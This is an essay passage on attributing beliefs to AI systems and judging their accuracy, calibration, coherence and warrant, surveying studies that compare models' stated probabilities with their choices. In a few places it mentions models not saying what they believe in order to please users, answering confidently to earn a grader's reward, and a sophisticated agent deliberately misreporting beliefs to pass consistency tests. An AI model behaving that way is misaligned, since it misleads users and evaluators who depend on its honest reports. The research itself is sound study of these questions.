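# When an AI System's Beliefs Are Warranted or Miscalibrated, and by Whose Objective

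## What it means for an AI system to believe something and to be wrong

People who build, study and use AI systems routinely talk as if the systems have beliefs. They say that a chatbot "thinks" a medicine is safe or "knows" the capital of Germany, and they call it overconfident when it gives a wrong date without hesitation. Most such systems are now large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next word in a large body of text and then fine-tune to produce answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Both stages reward outputs, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether anything behind those outputs counts as a belief and what would make such a belief mistaken.

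The disagreement matters in practice because a developer who finds a false answer will want to know whether the model lacked the information or had it and gave a different answer, since the remedies differ. It also matters when testing for deception. To deceive is to mislead knowingly, so a test for deception requires some account of what the model believes, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

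An AI system's belief is a state that an observer attributes to it. The state represents things as being a certain way and helps to predict what the system says and does. Calling it a belief leaves open whether the system has a mind. Beliefs come in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. A system with a credence of 0.2 in a claim treats that claim as 20% likely to be true. An outright belief is roughly a high credence. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares philosophers' definitions of knowledge with the way computer scientists use the word. For a language model to believe something outright, the paper adds, its confidence must be high relative to the rival answers, since most models can assign a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

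### Where to look for a belief

A model's answers, including the probabilities it states, are the most obvious evidence of what it believes, but they vary with the wording of the question. Fierro and colleagues note that a model may complete one sentence about the German capital with "Berlin" and a differently phrased one with "Hamburg". *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, therefore attributes a belief to a model only when its answers stay consistent across several related questions. Larger models passed this check more often.

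An AI system's actions can be evidence of its beliefs, and can correct what it says about them. Decision theorists have long inferred people's credences from their choices. For example, someone who chooses a dollar if it rains tomorrow over a dollar if it snows shows that she thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this method works for language models, because a model cannot receive the dollar and might not care about it if it could. They also wrote that language models do no long-term planning, but that has since changed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools, that break a task into steps, write and test code across many files, and try again when a plan fails. An agent that rewrites a function to remove a bug behaves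 as though it believes the bug is there.

A model's stated credence can also conflict with its choices. Smolin and Wilder imagine a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not, so at 60% it gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, and it gains points on average at any credence above one in three. The model may have based its choice on something other than the 60% credence, or it may have used that credence and declined the bet because it is averse to risk.

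Researchers can also look at what the system's activations encode. Activations are the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a prompt. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from those numbers without seeing the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein emphasize an experiment with the board game Othello, in which researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes could still determine from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers then altered the activations by hand, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The edit matters because a probe alone might pick up information that the network contains but does not use.

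Representing a board position is still some way from having a general capacity for belief. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports a search for something closer, an internal marker of truth. In large models, probes found a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones well. Shifting the activations along that direction reliably changed behaviour, though coherence was only moderate. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that such methods are too fragile to support claims about belief unless they are anchored in behaviour.

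### Interpretationists and sceptics

Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is only evidence of belief or all there is to it. Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson made prominent, takes the second position. It holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its actions on the assumption that it is rational, and that no particular inner state has to accompany them. The rival view, representationalism, requires an inner state that represents the claim and plays the right part in producing behaviour. For interpretationists, being predictable is not enough to have beliefs, since a clock is very predictable and nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to it to tell what it will do next. Wilder, in a blog post on what he calls "LLM psychology", adds that an observer has to assume rationality, because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre mixture of beliefs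 and preferences.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, because they hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The same act is therefore evidence for different beliefs depending on the goal behind it. For example, a man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain, or he may want a walking stick.

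Sceptics reject the vocabulary of belief altogether. *AI and World Models* (2026) states, "Inside the LLM, there are no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence", and treats the human habit of inferring minds from conversation as a source of error. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, is more measured. He warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are, and he urges writers to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. He argues that a bare language model does not really know anything because, at bottom, it only predicts sequences of words.

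Herrmann and Levinstein answer that the sceptic confuses what training optimised with how the trained system achieves it. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants rather than tracking the truth, yet people do track the truth in many domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook might likewise do better by representing some physics. The reply shows that the sceptic's inference fails, but it does not establish that models have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that models may turn out to have none.

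Instability is a stronger reason to doubt that AI systems have beliefs. Small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that a model's apparent beliefs shift easily with context and that models readily respond to a described situation by playing a role. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to models. They sketch two replies but leave the question open. Each conversation might count as a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the varied answers might all serve a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case the model does not always say what it believes.

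Evaluators can assess a model's beliefs without first settling whether it really has any. When an evaluator says that a model believes a book appeared in 1974, they are predicting that the model will give that year under other phrasings, rely on it in later steps and bet on it at suitable odds. Those predictions can fail, and even a sceptic can check them. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number, inferred from some of a capable model's responses to a case, predicted its other responses to that case well. They concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the number is a belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers the term "quasi-belief" for people who want to make the predictions without taking on the metaphysics. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that Chalmers presents the term as a stipulation.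 It refers to exactly what interpretationists call belief and leaves open whether they are right to call it that.

Some questions depend on how the dispute is resolved, such as whether anything can harm a language model by frustrating its desires. But asking whether a model's credences are accurate requires only that the model have a state stable enough to compare with the facts. If an observer can't use a model's answers to one prompt to predict anything about its answers to the next, the model has no belief to call mistaken.

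### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and warrant

A belief can be wrong in several senses, and a system can do well by one measure and badly by another.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. A model that believes Hamburg is the capital of Germany is inaccurate, and a model with 90% credence that the capital is Berlin is more accurate than one with 60%. Scoring rules quantify the difference.

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. For example, 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% should be true. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains in a town on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated over the years, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Calibration is also a property of a series of forecasts, so rain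 on one of her 30% days doesn't show that she is miscalibrated.

A system's beliefs are coherent when they agree with one another under logic and the rules of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein use the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. Nobody knows which it is, but it must be one or the other, so the two probabilities must sum to 100%. If a model gives 70% to even and 60% to odd, an evaluator can tell that it has made an error without knowing the number of stars. However, a system's beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still all be false.

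A belief is warranted, or justified, when the believer formed it in a good way, given the evidence and the process, even if it proves false. Fierro and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a judge follows an impeccable procedure but finds the wrong man guilty because the evidence was fabricated. His belief is warranted but false. Someone who believes a letter will come on Tuesday because her horoscope says so has no warrant for that belief, even if the letter comes. A belief held for good reasons can also be true by luck. In another case that Fierro and colleagues retell, John mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because there is a real sheep in the field, hidden from his view.

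The gap between accuracy and warrant is unusually wide for AI systems because developers control the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that developers could use training data and prompts to trick a model into terrible beliefs that were entirely reasonable given what it had seen. The two philosophers still test for accuracy rather than reasonableness, partly for the practical reason that it is easy to check an answer against a fact but hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the high-quality internet.

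### The obscure book

None of these measures yet accounts for the purpose of a belief. An AI system has at least three candidate objectives, and they can diverge even on a simple question about a book.

Suppose developers fine-tune a language model on a large set of factual questions. An automatic grader gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A user then asks the model when an obscure novel first appeared. The model's best guess is 1974, with a credence of 20%, and the rest is spread thinly over other years. An evaluator might have learned this by asking the model for a probability, offering it bets, or sampling its answer many times. The model replies, without hedging, that the novel came out in 1974.

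The training objective is the loss or reward that training actually optimised, which here is the point the grader awards. Answering "1974" has a one in five chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so the reward favours guessing over admitting ignorance. If the grader checks only the year, "perhaps 1974, but I doubt it" would have earned as much as a flat "1974", so the reward doesn't depend on whether the system admits its doubt.

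The intended purpose is what developers, deployers or users want the system to do. The user presumably wants the correct year, or at least a warning that the model is unsure. If the model's 20% confidence in 1974 is calibrated and she copies that year into a bibliography, it will be wrong in four out of five cases like this one.

The system's own objective is the goal that best explains what the trained system does, and it may differ from both of the others. Interpretationists would call it the desire we attribute to the system along with the belief. The same reply about the novel fits several such goals. The model may be trying to produce whatever a grader would mark correct, in which case it is sensible to answer "1974" without qualification, even with a credence of only 20%. It may be trying to inform the user, in which case that answer conveys far more confidence than the model has. Or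 it may be trying to sound like a reference book.

There may be nothing wrong with the model's 20% credence. It is calibrated if one in five of the model's guesses at this level of confidence turns out right. If the model's probabilities for all the possible years add up to 100%, they are coherent in that respect, and they are warranted if the model arrived at them sensibly from scraps of text about the author's other novels. A catalogue might confirm 1974, which would make the reply true by luck without changing anything else about the case. Has the model made an error, and if so, was it in what it believed or in what it said?

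## Inferring beliefs from answers and choices

A model might answer "1974" without hedging because it has 95% confidence in that year and its goal is to inform the user. Another might give the same answer with only 20% confidence because its goal is to earn the grader's point. If both have equally little information about the novel, the first is overconfident, while the second has a reasonable belief but expresses it misleadingly. A developer would have to correct them in different ways, but couldn't tell from this answer alone which correction was needed.

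### Beliefs and desires explain choices together

Decision theorists usually suppose that an agent combines how likely each outcome is with how good or bad it would be. A choice reveals only the combination. For example, a software agent could gain 8 points for freeing up space by deleting a folder of old files, but it leaves the folder alone. It may assign a 1% chance that someone still needs the files and count that outcome as a loss of 1,000 points, or it may assign a 10% chance and count the loss as 100 points. Both give an expected loss of 10 points (0.01 × 1,000 or 0.10 × 100), which exceeds the gain. An experimenter could raise the reward until the agent deleted the folder, at just over 10 points, and would still know only the product of the probability and the loss.

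The two explanations require different fixes. If people need such files one time in a hundred, the agent with 10% credence overestimates the danger, and better evidence should help it. The agent with 1% credence already has the probability right, so developers who dislike its caution would have to change how heavily it weighs the loss.

A side bet might tell the two apart. Suppose the experimenter offers the agent extra points if someone needs the files. With 1% credence, the agent should accept only odds better than 99 to 1, while with 10% credence it should accept any odds better than 9 to 1. But this works only if the agent cares about the points and values a point equally whether or not someone needs the files.

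Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on how the world turns out. This can make it impossible to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. For example, a bet might gain an agent r points if a data centre floods and lose it one point if the centre stays dry. An agent with a credence of 20% in a flood, who values points equally either way, accepts when 0.2r is more than 0.8, so r must exceed 4. Another agent has a credence of one in three, but points are worth only half as much to it after a flood. It accepts when ⅓ × ½ × r is more than ⅔, so r must again exceed 4, and the two agents accept exactly the same bets. In general, doubling the odds an agent gives to a state while halving the value of everything in that state leaves all its choices unchanged.

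This problem affects the best-known way of inferring beliefs from choices, a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage. As Wilder summarises it, an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, which observers can call its beliefs. Those probabilities are unique only under the convention that a prize has the same utility in every state. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind dropped this convention and also asked what the agent would prefer in hypothetical situations where the experimenter specifies the probabilities. Those answers reveal what each prize is worth to the agent in each state, and its ordinary choices then reveal its own probabilities.

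### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Unlike Savage's coherent agent, real agents make mistakes, so an observer also has to judge how competently an agent pursues what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for a machine that tries to learn a person's goals by watching them. They call the person's behaviour a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every situation. They model the policy as the product of a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. They assume that the machine already knows the policy perfectly, so it would learn nothing by watching for longer.

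Even so, the machine can't work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. The agent that leaves the folder alone may want to keep the files and be good at getting what it wants, or it may want to delete them and be hopeless at it. Acting on a guess is also risky. Whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits all the observations makes its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, at least half the worst possible regret.

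Preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do to get around results of this kind, can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of a policy must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. Some absurd explanations are barely longer. For example, the person might want nothing and act by reflex, want to do exactly what they do in each situation and do it flawlessly, or hate everything they do and always choose what they hate most. Reversing the goals and the planner together also turns any sensible explanation into its opposite while adding almost nothing to its length.

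The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record the details of human irrationality. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, so the explanation would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer, but they do not prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, so their result holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

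Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree. An observer who makes a modest assumption may still be able to infer the remaining beliefs and goals, but the choice of assumption needs a defence.

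Asking the agent directly doesn't help by itself. When a language model writes "there is a 10% chance that someone needs these files", that sentence is another output of its policy, and an observer needs some reason to think it reflects the estimate behind the model's other actions.

### Acting as though one had observed it

One response is to define belief by behaviour in a setting where the agent's goals are already known. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, take such a definition from earlier work on causal games. A causal game is a diagram of the facts, decisions and payoffs in an interaction, with arrows showing what affects what. Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was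 false.

A war game illustrates the definition. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat, and a second player, the target, sees its choice and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak opponent. The signaller mainly wants to avoid an attack, so its best policy is to defend even when it is weak, and the target's best reply is to attack only if it sees a retreat. Suppose the signaller is weak. It defends, and the target does not attack. The target would have acted the same way if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

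The requirement that the agent would have acted differently rules out attributing beliefs that make no difference to its behaviour. For example, a target that never attacked anyone would have no belief about the signaller's strength, even if not attacking was a good response to a strong opponent.

However, the definition can count caution as belief. The software agent with 1% credence leaves the folder alone, just as it would if it had seen that someone needed the files, and it would delete the folder if it had seen that nobody did. By the definition, it therefore believes that someone needs the files, although it thinks this is 99% likely to be false. The definition identifies the assumption an agent acts on, which can be very different from the agent's credence when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

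### Writing the payoffs into the prompt

Experimenters who study language models can also specify the goal themselves by writing the payoffs into the prompt. This fixes the values so that the experimenter can learn the model's probabilities. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed the reverse, which was to fix the probabilities to learn an agent's values.

Smolin and Wilder did this in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile from a United States health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the scientific domain, it read the materials of a social-science experiment and forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average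 outcome. The researchers tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

They collected 16 outputs for each case. Three were judgements of likelihood: a numerical probability, a rating on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these decisions had no stated payoffs, and the other 12 were four decision problems, each presented in three ways.

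The versions are equivalent because they imply the same threshold for screening. Take a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. At a credence of p, it gains pr − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the threshold is 20%. A model told that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test should also screen above 20%, and so should one told to screen anyone whose probability is at least 20%. Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, for thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

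They then asked whether one number per case could account for all 16 outputs. Their statistical model assigns each case a hidden value z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and treats the outputs as independent of one another once z is fixed. The probability of answering yes to question j follows

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j greater than zero,

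where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z). Since β_j is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. A large β_j means that the model switches sharply from no to yes, and α_j and β_j together fix the value of z at which it is equally likely to give either answer. The reported probabilities scatter around z, so they set its scale.

Smolin and Wilder estimated these curves on some cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the likelihood judgements alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95. This index is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order; guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The predictions also accounted for 60–90% of the variance in the outputs. Weaker models scored much lower.

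A flexible enough formula can fit almost any data, so predicting decisions it wasn't fitted to is a harder test. Smolin and Wilder fitted shared curves on two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and predicted decisions in the third. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60–80% of the variance. Adding a second hidden number or making the curves more flexible brought no detectable improvement.

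For the best models, Smolin and Wilder found that the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that they got from all the other answers together. An evaluator can therefore learn most of what a strong model will do in tasks like these by asking it for a probability. The probabilities that weak models reported predicted their decisions much less well, and those decisions depended less on any common belief.

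The less capable models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action under another framing. Such a model may give a probability of 60% and then decline odds of 2 to 1 because its threshold for betting is too high, even though its decisions still vary with the same underlying estimate. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that they do not hold as probabilities and that they convert inconsistently into numbers and actions. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely, these effects largely disappeared and the fitted thresholds were close to those in the prompts.

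Beliefs also varied between instances of the same model, where an instance is the model together with the text of a particular conversation. For 30 cases in each domain, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about the question five separate times, and drew five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. One instance's answers helped predict another's decisions, but an instance's own answers generally predicted its decisions better, so a belief depends partly on the model and partly on the conversation.

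### What the stated payoffs assume

Inferring beliefs in this way requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, namely that the model adopts the payoffs in the prompt as its goal and pursues that goal competently. A model might instead dislike gambling, or have learned in training to recommend medical tests whenever it is in doubt. When it declines a bet that its stated probability would justify, the experimenter has to decide whether to attribute the mismatch to the stated probability or to how the model applied the payoffs. Smolin and Wilder attribute it to how the model applied the payoffs, because their statistical model takes the scale of belief from the probability reports.

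The results for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, make the assumption more plausible. If the model privately held quite different credences, it would have to misreport its probabilities and misapply the payoffs in ways that cancelled out at all four thresholds and in all three framings. Choices alone can't exclude this, as the flood example shows, but it is much more contrived than supposing that the model estimates a probability and follows the instructions.

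The experiment provides less evidence about how a model behaves when nobody has stated the payoffs. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, so a strong model could write down an estimate each time and compare it with the threshold. That regularity supports attributing a belief to the model, but a coding agent deciding whether to delete a folder may not make such an explicit comparison. The tests also covered only single decisions about yes-or-no facts.

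### Confidence and action out of step

Other studies from the past year have found less agreement between what models report and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence models express on fixed sets of questions with their behaviour in interactive settings, and found that the two do not align. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that those tests included whether models bet in the direction their beliefs would suggest.

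Yamin and colleagues looked for mismatches between models' answers and choices without assuming an objective for the models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout four medical diagnosis tasks. In one conversation, a model reported the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation with the same evidence, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

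If the reported probability reflects all the model's information about the patient's condition, the decision should add nothing to it. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of disease for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses the disease in twenty of them. If those twenty are ill more often than the other eighty, the model had information that it left out of its report. Yamin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and task, counting GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. In every combination, the decisions carried some extra information, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

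Decisions should also shift towards diagnosis as the reported probability rises, and they clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the evidence was compatible with no shift over part of the probability range. In the remaining one, the task about children with fever, Llama 4 Scout's decisions shifted away from diagnosis.

Even these cautious tests need a normative assumption. Yamin and colleagues let an agent's utility depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the patient's record. Without this restriction, any behaviour would fit an agent that likes taking certain actions for certain records, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. The tests also cannot determine the scale of a belief. A model that halved every probability before reporting it would pass exactly as before, because its patients would stay in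 the same groups and the same order. An observer could explain its decisions as the result of an unusually strong dislike of missing a case. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

Similar gaps appear in games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models failed to turn accurate estimates of hidden facts into good moves, even after stating those estimates. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that models playing a board game with hidden information stated their beliefs fluently but with poor calibration, and that their actions diverged from those beliefs. The share of illegal moves rose from 1.2% to 20% as games went on, so losing track of the board may explain part of the problem.

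Models can also be wrong about the reasons for their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four families of models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes (for drugs, efficacy, adherence, safety and durability), each at a low, medium or high level. Freedman and Toni used a model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, and these weights predicted 80.4% of its new choices. The attribute the model named as most important was the one with the greatest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time.

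Some mismatches reflect near-ties between attributes. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, the one the model named differed from the estimated one 42% of the time, compared with 11% where one attribute was well ahead. Freedman and Toni then tested 314 mismatches by removing attributes. Removing the attribute their estimate identified changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. This is causal evidence that the choices contain information missing from the stated reasons.

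It is less clear that the weights reveal beliefs. The model had to choose the drug that would best improve a patient's outcome over five years, but the prompts did not define a good outcome. A heavy weight on safety could mean that the model believes safe drugs lead to better outcomes, or that it cares more about avoiding harm. Without stated payoffs to fix the goal, the weights combine the model's beliefs with its values.

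### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If models use their confidence, they should decline to answer when it is low. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a test in which models first had to answer each question and later could abstain. All four models without extended reasoning abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o abstained on 84.6% of those it had got wrong and 65.1% of those it had got right. For Qwen 3 235B, the figures were 13.1% and 6.8%. Abstentions therefore carry some information about correctness, but the two models had very different thresholds for answering.

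These rates don't establish that confidence causes abstention, since an unfamiliar topic might lead to both low confidence and a refusal. To establish that, an experimenter has to change a model's confidence while keeping the question the same and see whether the decision changes. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer instead tests whether the model applies its confidence sensibly. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when its credence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or 80% when λ is 4. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) used prompts with this scoring rule. Models reported useful levels of confidence but mostly failed to use them well in deciding when to abstain.

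### Breaking the rules of probability

Models' reported probabilities also often conflict with one another. Suppose a model thinks that 30% of patients like this one smoke, that smokers among them have a 40% chance of the disease, and that non-smokers have a 10% chance. The overall probability of disease must be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%. Yamin and colleagues asked models for every probability in such calculations and found errors typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true frequencies. No model was consistently the best, and models whose decisions fitted their reported probabilities well did not necessarily do well on this test. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) also found internal inconsistencies in models' probabilistic beliefs in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*.

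*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a confidence score with such violations does not express a belief at all. According to the paper, a score can track accuracy on average, for example by staying close to a single value, while its individual numbers are inconsistent with one another. Anyone who uses the score to decide when to abstain or whom to consult then has no consistent probability to work with. But Yamin and colleagues hold that an agent can sincerely have beliefs that break the probability rules, and Smolin and Wilder point out that people's beliefs break them too.

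A rule that only coherent agents have beliefs would be too strict, because it would deny beliefs to most people. But incoherence limits how precisely anyone can rely on a reported number. If a model assigns 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, at least one figure is wrong by five percentage points or more. An error of that size hardly matters to someone who will act on any probability above 20%, but it could reverse the decision if the threshold were 58%.

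### Why the findings differ

Differences between models account for part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder would have reached a pessimistic conclusion if they had tested only their weaker models, and Yamin and colleagues found the largest discrepancies in Llama 4 Scout. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which larger models violated logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had no consistent advantage over the other models in the calculations about patients.

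The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder's models read the transcript of a Werewolf game and answered one question about it, without playing. The models in the hidden-information board game had to keep track of a changing position over many moves and choose actions without a formula relating probability to payoff. A model could have an accurate estimate in both settings but use it only where the prompt makes its relevance obvious.

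High predictability in one study and widespread incoherence in another can both be correct descriptions of the same model, partly because the studies use different measures. A concordance index measures only whether cases are in the right order. If a model halved all its probabilities, the order would stay the same, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to 50% instead of 100%. The model could therefore score perfectly on concordance while breaking a basic rule of probability. A statistical test of whether decisions carry any extra information can also detect a discrepancy too small to matter much in practice.

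*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models frequently break the rules of probability when researchers collect their answers in separate conversations, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that different lines of reasoning lead instances of one model to different estimates. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain in one conversation and a 50% chance of no rain in another, the total is 110%, even though each conversation may be coherent. Treating every conversation as a separate believer removes the contradiction, but an evaluator who asks one instance for its credence then learns less about the instance that will act.

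A model can give coherent answers within a dialogue and still draw poor inferences from evidence. Bayes' theorem determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models working without explicit reasoning got the size of this change wrong, even in a simple setting where the researchers could calculate the right answer.

### Coherent beliefs without warrant

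Smolin and Wilder's prediction scores compare a model's answers with each other, not with the facts. Suppose a model's estimates of kidney disease risk are three times what patients' records support, so it gives 45% for a patient whose record supports 15%. The model recommends screening at a threshold of 33.3%. It also accepts the equivalent bet, and its stated preference is to order a needless test rather than miss a case at the given costs. A single degree of belief, 45%, predicts all of this behaviour, even though the patient's record supports only 15%.

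Overconfident agents can be consistent in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) compares models' predictions of their own success with their decisions about whether to attempt tasks where failure is penalized. An agent might gain one point for completing a task and lose three for failing. If it expects to succeed 90% of the time, it expects to gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points per attempt, so accepting is reasonable given its credence. If it really succeeds half the time, it loses an average of one point per attempt. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent's choices fit its credence will miss the overconfidence.

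Whether an agent's 90% confidence in completing a task is warranted depends on how it arrived at that figure. An agent that had completed nine of ten similar tasks would have good reason for it, even if the next batch proved unexpectedly hard, but an agent that gives 90% for every task regardless of its record would not. Both would accept the same jobs, so an evaluator could distinguish them only by examining their evidence and changing it to see whether their estimates moved.

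## Which standard applies: training, intended purpose or the system's own use

When an agent gives itself a 90% chance of completing a task, it is clear what the estimate is about, and the agent's record shows whether it was too high. It is harder to say what a state inside a neural network is about, and therefore when it is wrong. Suppose a pattern of activations in an image-recognition network appears whenever a picture contains a horse, but a photograph of a cow at night also produces it. Most people would say that the network has mistaken the cow for a horse. But the pattern could also be taken to mean "horse, or cow at night", in which case the network has classified the picture correctly.

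Philosophers call this the problem of misrepresentation, or the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between two speakers, John and Steve, introduces it to researchers who study the insides of neural networks. Steve explains that early physical accounts of thought, most famously Fred Dretske's, held that a state represents whatever it carries information about. These accounts can't explain error, because anything that regularly triggers a state becomes part of what the state means. They also have trouble with thoughts about Santa Claus, who can't correlate with anything because he doesn't exist.

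John points out that most methods for interpreting networks also look for correlations. A researcher who finds a pattern that responds to horses and to some cows may conclude that it has several unrelated meanings, when it has one meaning and the network sometimes misapplies it. One commenter adds that the researcher's tools may have isolated an imperfect copy of the network's real horse detector, or that later layers may correct the mistake before it affects the output.

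Steve also asks whose standard makes the second firing an error. When a classifier labels a raccoon a cat, people call this an error because they want the classifier to pick out cats. Similarly, a false sentence in Wikipedia misrepresents the world only because readers take it to describe the world. A language model that writes that the earth is flat may be making no mistake "by its own lights", since it may be predicting the next words very well. The model is wrong about the earth only if something makes the earth's shape the standard for its states.

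### Training as the source of the standard

A stopped heart is still supposed to pump blood. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains facts like this by history. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it helped animals with hearts survive, which is why animals have hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise is only a by-product because it didn't help animals survive. In the same way, a brain state could have the function of indicating horses, and it would malfunction when it responded to a cow. Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics.

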